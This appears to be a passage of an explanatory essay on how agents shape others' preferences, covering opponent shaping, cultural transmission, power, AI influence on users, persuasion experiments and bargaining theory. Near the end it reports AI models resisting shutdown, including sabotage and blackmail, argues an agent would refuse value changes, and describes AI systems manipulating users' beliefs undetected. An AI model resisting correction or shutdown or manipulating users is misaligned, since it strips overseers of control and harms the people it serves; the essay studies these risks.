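The figures are average payoffs per round after training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 each. The shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The opponent ended up with 0.10, although always defecting would have earned it at least 1. Players who respond optimally would also never allow the matching pennies result. Choosing preferences achieves nothing in a zero-sum game between such players, but a learner that treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment can be led into predictable mistakes.

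In the Stag Hunt, the same ability helped both players. Without a shaper, 90% of training runs ended with both agents hunting hare. With one, the agents consistently learned to hunt stag, and each agent's average payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper still pursued only its own payoff, but in this game it could do no better than when both agents hunted stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's own payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it liked mutual cooperation best. Both agents then learned to cooperate, and the opponent's average payoff rose to 2.86. When the shaper instead cared about the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for it to cooperate and its opponent to defect. Its general concern for the other player left it open to exploitation, like the altruists in the earlier sections.

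These experiments used one small model, games with two actions, and agents that could not talk to each other. Larger models might be better at shaping others or at resisting it. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied shaping to a more complex setting, a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. Under the default settings, investors made little difference to the results, even when they cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental and social records. The researchers therefore made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, which created a conflict between private and collective interests. Agents trained with a shaping method then achieved greater total wealth than ordinary learners, including those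 rewarded for funding responsible companies.

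## Changing what another agent values

A payment works only as long as someone keeps paying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can get Column to cooperate with a defector by paying just over 1, but Row has to pay again every time they play. If Column came to care about the result for its own sake, Row could stop paying.

Akerlof and Kranton describe how West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tries to change its cadets' preferences. It wants cadets to think of themselves as officers above all else, so that they feel bad if they fall short of an officer's ideals. An officer who feels this way does not need a separate reward for each act of duty. Akerlof and Kranton point out that the standard economic model, in which preferences never change and utility depends only on money, cannot represent such a programme.

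Changing another agent's values may cost more at first than paying the agent in each game. Suppose each payment costs Row 1.1 and changing Column's values costs 11. Row breaks even on the change after ten games, if it lasts that long.

### Values, beliefs and incentives

Suppose Column has always defected against defectors but now cooperates with one. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Row has promised Column 1.1 for cooperating, which is more than the 1 Column would get by defecting.
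- Someone has convinced Column, wrongly, that cooperating with a defector pays 2 instead of 0.
- Column has come to care about Row's payoff.

The promise changes Column's incentives and the lie changes its beliefs, but neither changes its values. An observer who sees only that Column cooperates cannot tell whether its incentives, its beliefs or its values have changed.

Watching Column in other situations would help show whether it cares about Row. If the payments end or someone tells Column the truth, it will go back to defecting unless it cares about Row. If it does care, it will keep cooperating as long as that does Row enough good. But these tests rely on assumptions about what Column believes. For example, it might keep cooperating after the payments end because it expects them to start again.

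In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish between preferences that change because a person learns something and "fundamental" changes in what the person wants. They treat a preference as a mental state that causes choices, so two people could make the same choice because of different preferences. Many economists have instead used "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices. On that view, there is no further fact about what lies behind the pattern.

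*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) offers a model in which a person's fundamental preferences change when they start or stop paying attention to some property of the options. In one example, a person chooses among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. With both properties in mind, the person ranks sweet and healthy cakes first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. If only sweetness comes to mind, the person prefers a cake that is only sweet to one that is only healthy.

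A baker who wants to sell the sweet cake therefore only has to keep the customer from thinking about health. The customer's ranking of the properties stays the same, so the old preference will return as soon as the customer thinks about health again. Such a change may be easy to make, but it is less likely to last than the change West Point wants.

Payments can also affect what people focus on. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who think about the money may overlook the good they are doing. An offer of money may therefore change a person's preferences as well as their incentives.

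### Making a rival care

Suppose Column comes to value each unit of Row's payoff at w units of its own. Column's assigned utility is then its own payoff plus w times Row's:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 5 | w > 2/3 |
| **Row defects** | 5w | 1 + w | w > 1/4 |

An altruist needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because Column gives up 1 to give a defecting Row an extra 4, but gives up 2 to give a cooperating Row an extra 3.

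A selfish Row therefore only needs to raise w just above 1/4. Row defects, as it would have done anyway, and Column cooperates. Row gets 5 instead of 1, and Column's true payoff falls from 1 to 0. Raising w above 2/3 would also make Column willing to cooperate when Row cooperates, but this doesn't help a Row that always defects.

When w is only slightly above 1/4, the result also depends on what Column expects Row to do. If w is 0.3, Column gains 0.2 by cooperating with a defector and loses 1.1 by cooperating with a cooperator, so it will cooperate only if it thinks the chance that Row will cooperate is below about 15%. If w is 0.5, that threshold rises to two thirds. A small change in Column's values works best for Row if Column also expects Row to defect.

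Concern for the other player can help both if it is mutual. If each values the other's payoff at more than 2/3 of its own, cooperation is dominant for both, and each gets a true payoff of 3 instead of 1. Weaker mutual concern is less reliable. If w is 0.5 for both, each wants to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. The game then has two equilibria in which one player exploits the other, and a third in which each cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets an average true payoff of about 2.56.

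Neither player gains by changing its values alone, so either someone else has to change both players' values, or each player has to make its own change conditional on the other's.

### Passing values on to children

Parents have more opportunity than most people to shape what someone else wants. In *Loyalty filters* (1984, first published in 1983), George Akerlof used "loyalty filter" to mean an experience that changes a person's loyalties or values. He assumed that experience can change values partly but not completely. People who can choose their experiences therefore have some choice over their values, and parents often make this choice for their children.

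Akerlof argued that most parents try to give their children values that will help them get along economically. He drew on Robert Coles's *Children of Crisis*, which describes how immigrants, sharecroppers and mountain families, among the poorest people in America, consciously taught their children values that would help them survive. These parents resemble the chooser in a preference game, because they influence what the child wants and judge the result by how well the child does.

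Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, instead assume what they call imperfect empathy. Parents can predict what a child with different values would do, but judge those actions by their own values. They therefore always prefer a child who shares their values, even if a child with other values would be just as happy.

In the model, everyone has one of two traits, a or b, and a fraction q of the population has trait a. A parent with trait a succeeds in passing it on directly with probability dₐ, which depends on the parent's effort. If this fails, the child copies a randomly chosen member of the population. The chance that the child ends up with trait a is therefore

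dₐ + (1 − dₐ)q,

and the share of people with trait a changes at the rate

q(1 − q)(dₐ − d_b).

A trait spreads when parents who have it succeed in passing it on more often than other parents do. But parents with the more common trait have less reason to make an effort, because their children will probably pick it up anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a child with the same trait is worth an extra 0.6 to a parent with trait a and an extra 0.3 to a parent with trait b, and that achieving a success rate of d reduces the parent's payoff by d²/2. If q is the share of people with trait a, the best rates are 0.6(1 − q) for parents with trait a and 0.3q for those with trait b. When 90% of people have trait a, these rates are 0.06 and 0.27, so the share with trait a falls to about 88% in the next generation. The shares settle when two thirds of people have trait a and both rates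 are 0.2.

Bisin and Verdier prove that both traits survive whenever parents on each side try less hard to pass on their trait the more common it is, and stop trying if everyone shares it. A trait can therefore persist without giving its owners any material advantage, unlike in the evolutionary models from the first section. But if parents can pass on their trait directly only when the child also meets a role model who has it, parents in a small minority have little reason to try, and their trait can die out. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, find that one trait also takes over if parents have perfect empathy, and that history and expectations determine which one.

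Bisin and Verdier conclude that parents put too much effort into shaping their children's values. At the stable mix in the example, the two groups' efforts cancel out, so if all parents stopped trying, the share of each trait would stay the same and every parent would be spared the effort. But this argument leaves out how much parents care about whether their own child shares their trait. Effort raises the chance of that from 67% to 73% for parents with trait a, and from 33% to 47% for parents with trait b. In both groups, the higher chance adds 0.04 to a parent's payoff and the effort lowers it by 0.02, so the effort is worthwhile by the parents' own standards.

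People also choose values partly to win approval. In Robert Akerlof's model (*Value Formation*, 2017), adopting one's peers' values earns more of their esteem, but being different may bring more self-esteem. Anyone who tries to change a person's values may therefore meet resistance from that person's peers, or from the person if they want to stand apart.

### Power over what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes made the shaping of desires central to his account of power. Earlier writers had looked for power in one side getting its way in open conflict, or in the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes added a third dimension, in which people comply willingly because the powerful have influenced what they want. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes his suggestion that getting others to have the desires you want them to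 have is "the supreme exercise of power".

According to Lukes, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. If Row raises w to 0.3 and then exploits Column, this counts as power over Column if Column's interests are its original payoffs, but not if they are whatever Column wants now. Someone who gives both players a strong concern for each other raises both of their true payoffs, so this would not count as power over them in Lukes's sense.

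A common objection is that someone has to decide what people's real interests are. A critic who insists that people who say they are content have had their desires manipulated risks treating them as incapable of judging for themselves. One reply is that only the people concerned can say what their interests are, but they can still object to how others influenced them while they were forming those interests.

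Apparent consent may have other causes. The political scientist James Scott argued from studies of slavery, serfdom and caste that dominated people often only pretend to accept their domination, and express their dissent in private. Other people may stop wanting what they think they cannot have, without anyone trying to change their desires.

Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, accepts that people can go along with their own domination and may not recognise the reasons for their behaviour. But he distinguishes between those who dominate others knowingly and those who do so without realising it. Row manipulates Column knowingly, since Row picks w with the result in mind. In much of what Lukes described, nobody chooses the result deliberately, which makes it harder to analyse as a move in a game and harder to blame on anyone.

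### Judging by the old preferences or the new

When w is 0.3, Column approves of what Row has done. By Column's assigned utility, cooperating while Row defects is worth 1.5, compared with 1.3 for mutual defection. By its original payoffs, Column gets 0 instead of 1. Any w large enough to make Column cooperate with a defector also makes it prefer the result to mutual defection, so asking Column afterwards whether it is satisfied cannot reveal that Row has exploited it.

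People face a similar problem when they make choices that will change them. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student choosing a course of studies that might change which career they prefer. The student has to decide which preferences to consider when making the choice. When someone else causes the change, there is also a danger that that person will choose whichever new preferences best suit their own interests.

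In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for AI systems that serve people. The usual model of such a system has one fixed reward function, which represents what the person wants. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

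In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives in each round will choose to convert him if it plans for three or more rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

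They compared eight standards that an AI system could use:

| Standard | Preferences used to judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and may still reward influence |
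| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out improving on that path, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Those at each moment, with no planning ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence works at once |
| Privileged | One set that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to make that selection |
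| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could have, none of which may favour inaction | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

An AI system that relies on a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI system that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the system keeps him in it because his original self would have wanted that.

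Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not fully solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since the first step scores −100. But it will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click and makes users trust its recommendations less later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

The last standard in the table separates the two changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising only Column's w to 0.3 fails, because it leaves Column worse off by its original payoffs. Giving both players a w above 2/3 passes, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection under their old and new preferences. But the standard would also block changes that many people would welcome. For example, it would rule out an addiction treatment that makes a patient glad to be sober if the patient preferred the drug in even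 one earlier state of mind.

Carroll and colleagues concluded that all eight standards either encourage some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They pointed out that people still manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) lists manipulation and the locking in of values among the risks of fitting AI models to individual users, but argues that developers can manage these risks by keeping certain safety limits the same for everyone. Such limits can forbid the worst kinds of influence, but developers still have to decide whether a model should serve the preferences a user had last year or those they have now.

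Manipulation is also difficult to detect from its results. The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that has to satisfy human preferences and can change them. Such an AI might turn people into fanatics for whichever goal it can satisfy most easily. A possible test for this is whether small changes to the AI's own goal would lead to very different human values. The test would miss an AI that turned people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because yes-men would suit an AI with almost any goal.

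### Experiments on persuasion

Recent experiments show that AI agents can shift what other agents and people say they think, but the experiments provide less evidence about lasting changes in values.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested persuasion between language models. The researchers placed copies of a model in social networks of 18 to 42 agents, where they could post, comment, repost and follow one another for ten rounds. One agent argued for a policy statement, and in half of the runs another argued against it. After each round, the researchers had the other agents rate their agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale, and converted the probabilities of the seven answers into a score from 0 to 1. They ran the experiment 4,400 times, covering 55 statements, five networks and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro).

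With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved towards the persuader's position by at least 0.10. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. With two opposing persuaders, the average final scores stayed much closer to the opinion the model gives without social context. In those runs, seeing about 50 posts from each persuader was associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards one side and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the other.

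When there was only one persuader, the number of its posts that an agent saw had almost no relation to how the agent's score moved in the next round, so it is unclear how much of the overall movement came from the persuader's arguments. The agents also rarely said that they had changed their minds, so someone who read only their messages would have missed much of the change. Only 0.18% of the messages stated a reversal, although 12.4% softened an earlier position.

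The experiment measured stated positions on policies, which can depend on beliefs about a policy's effects as well as on values. The researchers assigned each agent a starting position based on its place in the network, and each agent's prompt described its current position. The models did not change, and each run started over from assigned positions. The results therefore don't show that one agent can give another a lasting new preference.

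In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models persuade people. They asked 1,035 adults in Britain and the United States to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and to rate a related statement from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. In a repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ratings shifted by almost the same amount.

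Four existing methods for detecting manipulation failed to predict how far people's ratings moved. Language models that predicted the shifts directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. The ratings measured beliefs, such as whether companies generally act in users' best interests, rather than preferences.

Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and others that came closer to measuring preferences. People who talked to an AI with a hidden manipulative objective shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as the objective combined with explicit psychological strategies. But a person may choose a bad investment either because they have come to enjoy risk or because the AI has misled them about the likely return. To show that values had changed, an experiment would need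 to correct any false beliefs, keep the incentives the same, and check some time later whether people still chose differently.

### Would an AI agent accept new preferences?

The argument that agents protect their goals implies that an AI agent in Column's place should refuse to let Row raise the agent's w to 0.3, because its payoff, measured by its current goals, would fall from 1 to 0. It should accept mutual concern if it can verify that Row has changed too, because its payoff would then be 3. It would rather have only Row change.

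*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists changing preferences among the ways AI agents may differ from people in games. They ask whether an agent will let people reprogram its preferences, and cite experiments in which AI models resisted human control. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

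These experiments concern shutdown, which differs from a change of preferences. An agent that wants to finish a task might resist shutdown but accept a new preference that didn't affect the task. Another agent might accept a pause but resist a change that would permanently turn it against its current goal. Hadfield and Koh also cite research that casts doubt on whether today's language models have stable preferences. If they don't, a model may have little reason to resist a change, but whoever makes the change also has little reason to expect the new preferences to last.

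## How preferences decide the split in bargaining

In most negotiations, unlike in the ultimatum game, both sides can make proposals and neither has the last word. The split then depends on how each side feels about risk, delay and failure, so anyone who can change those feelings can change the split.

Suppose two players can divide one unit of money if they agree on the split, and otherwise get nothing. Player 1's share is x and player 2's is 1 − x. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed what economists now call the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the players' utility gains over having no agreement.

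Nash did not simply assume the product. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists the four conditions from which Nash derived it:

- No other agreement would make both players better off.
- Swapping the players' labels does not affect the result.
- The units in which each player's utility is measured do not matter.
- Removing divisions that the players would not have chosen does not affect the result.

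The product meets the third condition because doubling one player's utility numbers doubles the product for every possible split, so the same split still has the largest product.

### Aversion to risk

Let player 1's utility from its share be x^b and player 2's be (1 − x)^a, where both exponents are above 0 and at most 1. A player with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral, so it values a gamble at its average winnings. An exponent below 1 makes a player risk-averse. With an exponent of ½, for example, a guaranteed quarter of the unit is worth as much as a 50% chance of the whole unit, because the square root of ¼ is ½.

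The Nash solution maximises x^b(1 − x)^a. The same x maximises the logarithm, b ln x + a ln(1 − x), and at the maximum its slope is zero:

b/x = a/(1 − x), so x = b/(a + b).

Two risk-neutral players therefore split the unit equally. If player 2's exponent falls to ½, player 1 gets 1/(½ + 1), or two thirds.

Risk aversion weakens a bargainer because holding out for more puts the deal at risk. Suppose the players are about to split the unit equally, and each considers holding out for another 0.01. Player 1 would accept up to about a 2% risk of breakdown, because a 98% chance of 0.51 is worth about the same to it as a certain 0.50. Player 2, with an exponent of ½, would accept only about 1%. When player 1 has two thirds and player 2 has one third, each would accept about 1.5%, so they are equally willing to hold out.

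*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) cites a general result from 1981 that when two players bargain, each does better if their opponent is replaced by one who ranks the outcomes in the same way but is more averse to risk.

Rasmusen models the risk of breakdown directly. Each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to fail. In the simplest example, a player's share of the money equals its share of the total toughness, and the chance of failure is the total divided by 12. Each player chooses a toughness of 3, so they split the money equally if they agree, but the talks fail half the time. Other versions of the model still produce an equal split when the chance of failure is arbitrarily small. The split is equal because a player with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to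 be tough.

A more risk-averse player gets less in this model too, though the difference is smaller. With exponents of 1 and ½, player 1 gets about 59% of the money rather than two thirds.

### Pretending to be less afraid of risk

A bargainer who would do better with a different attitude to risk has a reason to fake one. Suppose an arbitrator asks both players for their utility functions and applies the Nash solution to their answers. Everyone knows that both want more money, so they can lie only about their attitudes to risk. Economists call this a distortion game.

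Player 1's share, b/(a + b), rises with b whatever player 2 reports, so reporting the highest permitted exponent is a dominant strategy. If the arbitrator accepts only reports of risk aversion or risk neutrality, that exponent is 1, so both players claim to be risk-neutral and split the money equally.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established this result for a single good and all concave utility functions, where each extra bit of money adds no more utility than the last. Yakar Kannai had shown in 1977 that the same logic applies to several goods when everyone knows how the players rank the possible bundles. Each player should then report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking.

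Falsely claiming to be risk-neutral helps whoever is more averse to risk. If the players' true utility exponents are 1 and ½, player 2 would get one third by telling the truth but one half by claiming to be risk-neutral. Player 1 is already risk-neutral, so it can't gain from the same lie. Player 2 could get the same result without lying by sending a risk-neutral delegate.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, asks why a player willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. The player could claim to enjoy risk by reporting a convex utility function such as x². If the players claim to like risk too much, both of their reported preferences will favor some gamble over any definite split. Gómez assumes that a coin toss then decides who gets everything.

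Under these rules, a report works as a demand. The Nash solution always gives each player at least half the utility it claims it would get from all the money. If player 1 reports x^2.4, it needs about three quarters of the money to reach half, because 0.75 to the power 2.4 is about 0.5. Player 2 can either make a report that leaves player 1 with at least three quarters or make one that leads to a coin toss.

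If player 2's true exponent is ½, a certain quarter is worth as much to it as the coin toss, so it would accept anything slightly above a quarter. Player 1 is truly risk-neutral and would rather toss the coin than accept less than half. Player 2's share therefore depends on which reports the players may make:

| Reports allowed | Player 2's share in an agreement |
|---|---|
| Only the truth | 1/3 |
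| Any that are risk-averse or risk-neutral | 1/2 |
| Any at all | From 1/4 to 1/2 |

Gómez obtains these figures in an equivalent example with two goods. In the last case there is no dominant strategy, and the split depends on who reports first. Player 1 can take about three quarters by committing to its report before player 2, whereas player 2 can secure half by going first. There are also equilibria in which both ask for too much and end up tossing the coin.

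### Several goods

When there are several goods, players may also lie about which goods they prefer. A buyer who badly wants the house might pretend to care mainly about the furniture. No single report is then best regardless of what the other players report, but some equilibria have a simple form.

Suppose two players are dividing one unit of bread and one of wine. If each player started with half of each good and traded at market prices, the two goods would have the same price, and player 1 would end up with two thirds of the bread and one third of the wine, leaving the rest for player 2. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that the players can also reach this allocation by bargaining with false utility functions.

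In that equilibrium, both players report that a unit of bread is worth exactly as much to them as a unit of wine. Player 2 has then claimed a utility of 2 from having everything, so the Nash solution must leave it with at least 1. Player 1 can therefore get no more than one unit in total, whatever it reports. Two thirds of a unit of bread and one third of a unit of wine is its favourite way to make up that total, so it has no reason to change its report. The same is true of player 2. (Their reports make many divisions look equally good, so their strategies must also say how to break ties.)

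Sobel's result covers a class of bargaining solutions, and Kıbrıs extends it to every rule that is efficient under the reported utilities and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. Kıbrıs also allows any number of players and includes public goods, which everyone shares. With public goods, the false reports lead to an allocation in which each player pays a personal price per unit and all want the same amount.

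These results apply to equilibria in which everyone reports a linear utility function, and the players may reach other equilibria. With public goods, Kıbrıs also generally needs to assume that everyone prefers having some of each good to lacking any one of them. Without that assumption, misreporting can lead to an agreement that both players would want to replace if they knew each other's true preferences.

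### Patience

Players' attitudes to delay also affect the split. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which the players take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 can accept it or make a counter-offer one period later. Each player values money received one period later at only a fraction of its value now. This fraction is the player's discount factor, written δ₁ for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2.

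Let x be what player 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y what player 2 keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

- 1 − x = δ₂y
- 1 − y = δ₁x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, which is slightly more than half because player 1 makes the first offer. If player 2 is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. Player 1 would still get about 0.643 if player 2 made the first offer, so patience matters more than the order of play in this case.

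The players agree immediately, so a principal can benefit from a patient delegate without having to wait. If player 2, whose discount factor is 0.8, sends a delegate with a factor of 0.95, its share rises from about 0.286 to 0.655. But player 1 can do the same. If both send delegates with factors of 0.99, player 1 gets 0.503 and the advantage disappears, just as it does when both players claim to be risk-neutral.

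Rasmusen points out that the discount factor can also represent the probability that the talks continue for another round. A player then accepts less because it fears losing the deal altogether. This makes the model similar to the explanation of risk aversion above, and more risk-averse players again get less.

### What each side gets without a deal

So far, failure has left both players with nothing. Suppose instead that player 1 would get d₁ and player 2 would get d₂. For risk-neutral players, the Nash solution maximises (x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂), which gives

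x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each player gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever remains. If the total is 1, and without a deal player 1 would get 0.4 and player 2 nothing, player 1's share is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Player 1 gains as much from lowering player 2's disagreement payoff as from raising its own by the same amount.

A delegate's contract can raise the disagreement payoff that counts in the negotiation. Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, considers a principal who pays a delegate a fraction α of what it wins, and a bonus β if the talks fail. The delegate and the other side then reach the Nash solution for their own payoffs, which gives the delegate's side a share of

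(α + β)/2α.

For example, suppose the delegate gets 12% of what it wins, or 0.06 if there is no deal. It then prefers no deal to any share below one half. This has the same effect as a disagreement payoff of 0.5, so the delegate wins 0.75. The delegate keeps 0.09 and the principal gets 0.66, compared with the 0.5 the principal would get by negotiating in person. The principal never has to pay the 0.06 because the two sides reach a deal.

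Kirstein finds that a bargaining delegate should get a small share of what it wins and a large bonus if the talks fail. Contract theory usually recommends giving a risk-neutral agent a large share of the result to motivate it to work hard. Suppose the parties are bargaining over one unit and the delegate could earn 0.1 elsewhere. The best contract pays the delegate 10% of what it wins, or 0.1 if the talks fail. The delegate then wins the whole unit, and the principal keeps 0.9.

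That extreme result is fragile, because neither the delegate nor the other side gains anything from agreeing. Even a slight dislike of the deal on either side would end the talks. The result also requires that the other side can see the contract. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024) also finds that the best contract gives the delegate a small share and a high reward for failure, and that the delegate's bargaining skill does not affect the optimal contract.

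Kirstein suggests that this may help explain why estate agents work for a commission of about 6%, which gives them little reason to push for a higher price. The model offers limited support for this, because a low commission strengthens the seller only if the agent also gets a bonus when a sale falls through. Without that bonus, β is zero and the agent's side gets one half whatever the commission is.

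### Tough delegates on both sides

*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) studies two parties who each choose a negotiator before the talks begin. In a leading case, each party chooses a negotiator whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had negotiated for themselves.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, shows that the damage depends on how much authority the negotiators have. Two countries each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. If a country spends x on the public good and the other spends y, a citizen of the first country gets a utility of

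θ ln(1 − x) + x + y,

where a higher θ means a stronger taste for the private good. Without an agreement, a citizen in charge would spend 1 − θ on the public good and ignore the benefit to the other country.

In each country, a principal (for example, the decisive voter) chooses a citizen to negotiate. In one of Segendorff's examples, both principals have a θ of 0.2:

| Who negotiates | θ of the negotiators | Each country's spending on the public good | Each principal's utility |
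|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| The principals | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates, but the principals decide what to spend if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates, who also decide what to spend if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Both kinds of delegation are worse for the principals than negotiating in person, and the second is worse than not negotiating at all. If the talks failed, a delegate with a θ of 0.5 would spend only 0.5 on the public good, whereas its principal would spend 0.8. Failure is therefore worse for the other country, so it concedes more. But each principal has the same reason to send such a delegate, and two delegates who care little about the public good agree to provide little of it.

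These delegates also have more concave utility functions than their principals, because a higher θ gives more weight to the curved part of the function. That alone would weaken them in bargaining, as in the earlier examples, but Segendorff finds that the harm they could do to the other side by letting the talks fail outweighs this effect.

In a second essay, Segendorff lets principals choose how much authority to give their delegates. In equilibrium they give full authority, even though limiting it might be expected to avoid the problem. The right to decide what happens after bargaining breaks down makes a delegate threatening, so neither principal wants to be the only one to withhold it.

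Delegates can also fail to agree because they misunderstand their instructions. *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993) studies principals who communicate imperfectly with their agents. When the agents fail to agree, as they sometimes do, they have to turn to another procedure, such as arbitration. In a 1992 paper, Burtraw found many equilibria when principals could choose from a broad class of utility functions. A small amount of noise in the instructions selects one of them, because each principal has to weigh a larger share against the risk that its agent will ask for too much.

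### Incompatible demands

Two commitments can clash, as in Schelling's house sale, even though each would have worked if the other side could still have given way. How common such failures are depends on how easily the players can back down.

In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur considers a buyer and a seller who each name a price and try to commit to it. Each attempt has only a small probability of success, and the other side cannot see whether it succeeded. A player whose attempt fails can either insist on its own price or compromise. If both compromise, they settle on a price in between, and if both insist, there is no sale.

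Each player can raise its demand until the other is only just willing to compromise. The other will accept a larger gap between their demands if it has more to lose from a breakdown or thinks the first player's commitment is more likely to be real. As the probabilities of commitment approach zero, the result approaches a version of the Nash solution that gives more weight to the player who is more likely to be committed. Suppose two risk-neutral players would normally split the gain equally. If one is three times as likely as the other to be committed, it gets three quarters of the gain, even though both are almost always free to back down.

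Tatur's example is again the Greek debt talks of 2015. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras promised in May not to back down on pensions and labour issues, but the preliminary agreement he signed in July crossed almost all of his government's red lines. In Tatur's model, such announcements can still be worthwhile because they affect the compromise the parties reach.

Stronger commitments can lead to worse results. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which attempts to commit succeed only some of the time and players may also wait. In its only equilibrium, both sides try to commit to taking everything, so they reach no agreement if both succeed. But when everyone knows exactly how much each player would lose by backing down, commitments typically change the split without preventing agreement.

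### Commitment races

If the first player to commit gets the larger share, both players have a reason to commit quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, described the danger of this in a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*. His argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, even if the other side made the threat because it expected the agent to give in. It will also make threats whenever it expects them to work.

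In Kokotajlo's argument, an agent comes first if it commits before learning what the other side has committed to, whether or not it acts earlier in time. This matters because an agent that already knows about the other's commitment will adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, although both would benefit from learning more first.

This can lead to disaster even if both agents only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most utility each could hope to get. Years later they meet, and they go to war because their standards differ.

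The two standards can differ by only a small amount. With the exponents of 1 and ½ used above, the Nash solution gives player 1 about 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 about 0.618 and player 2 about 0.382, because the square root of 0.382 is also about 0.618. If player 1 insists on the Nash share and player 2 on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 1.049. They would then lose the whole unit, even though the two standards differ by less than a twentieth of it.

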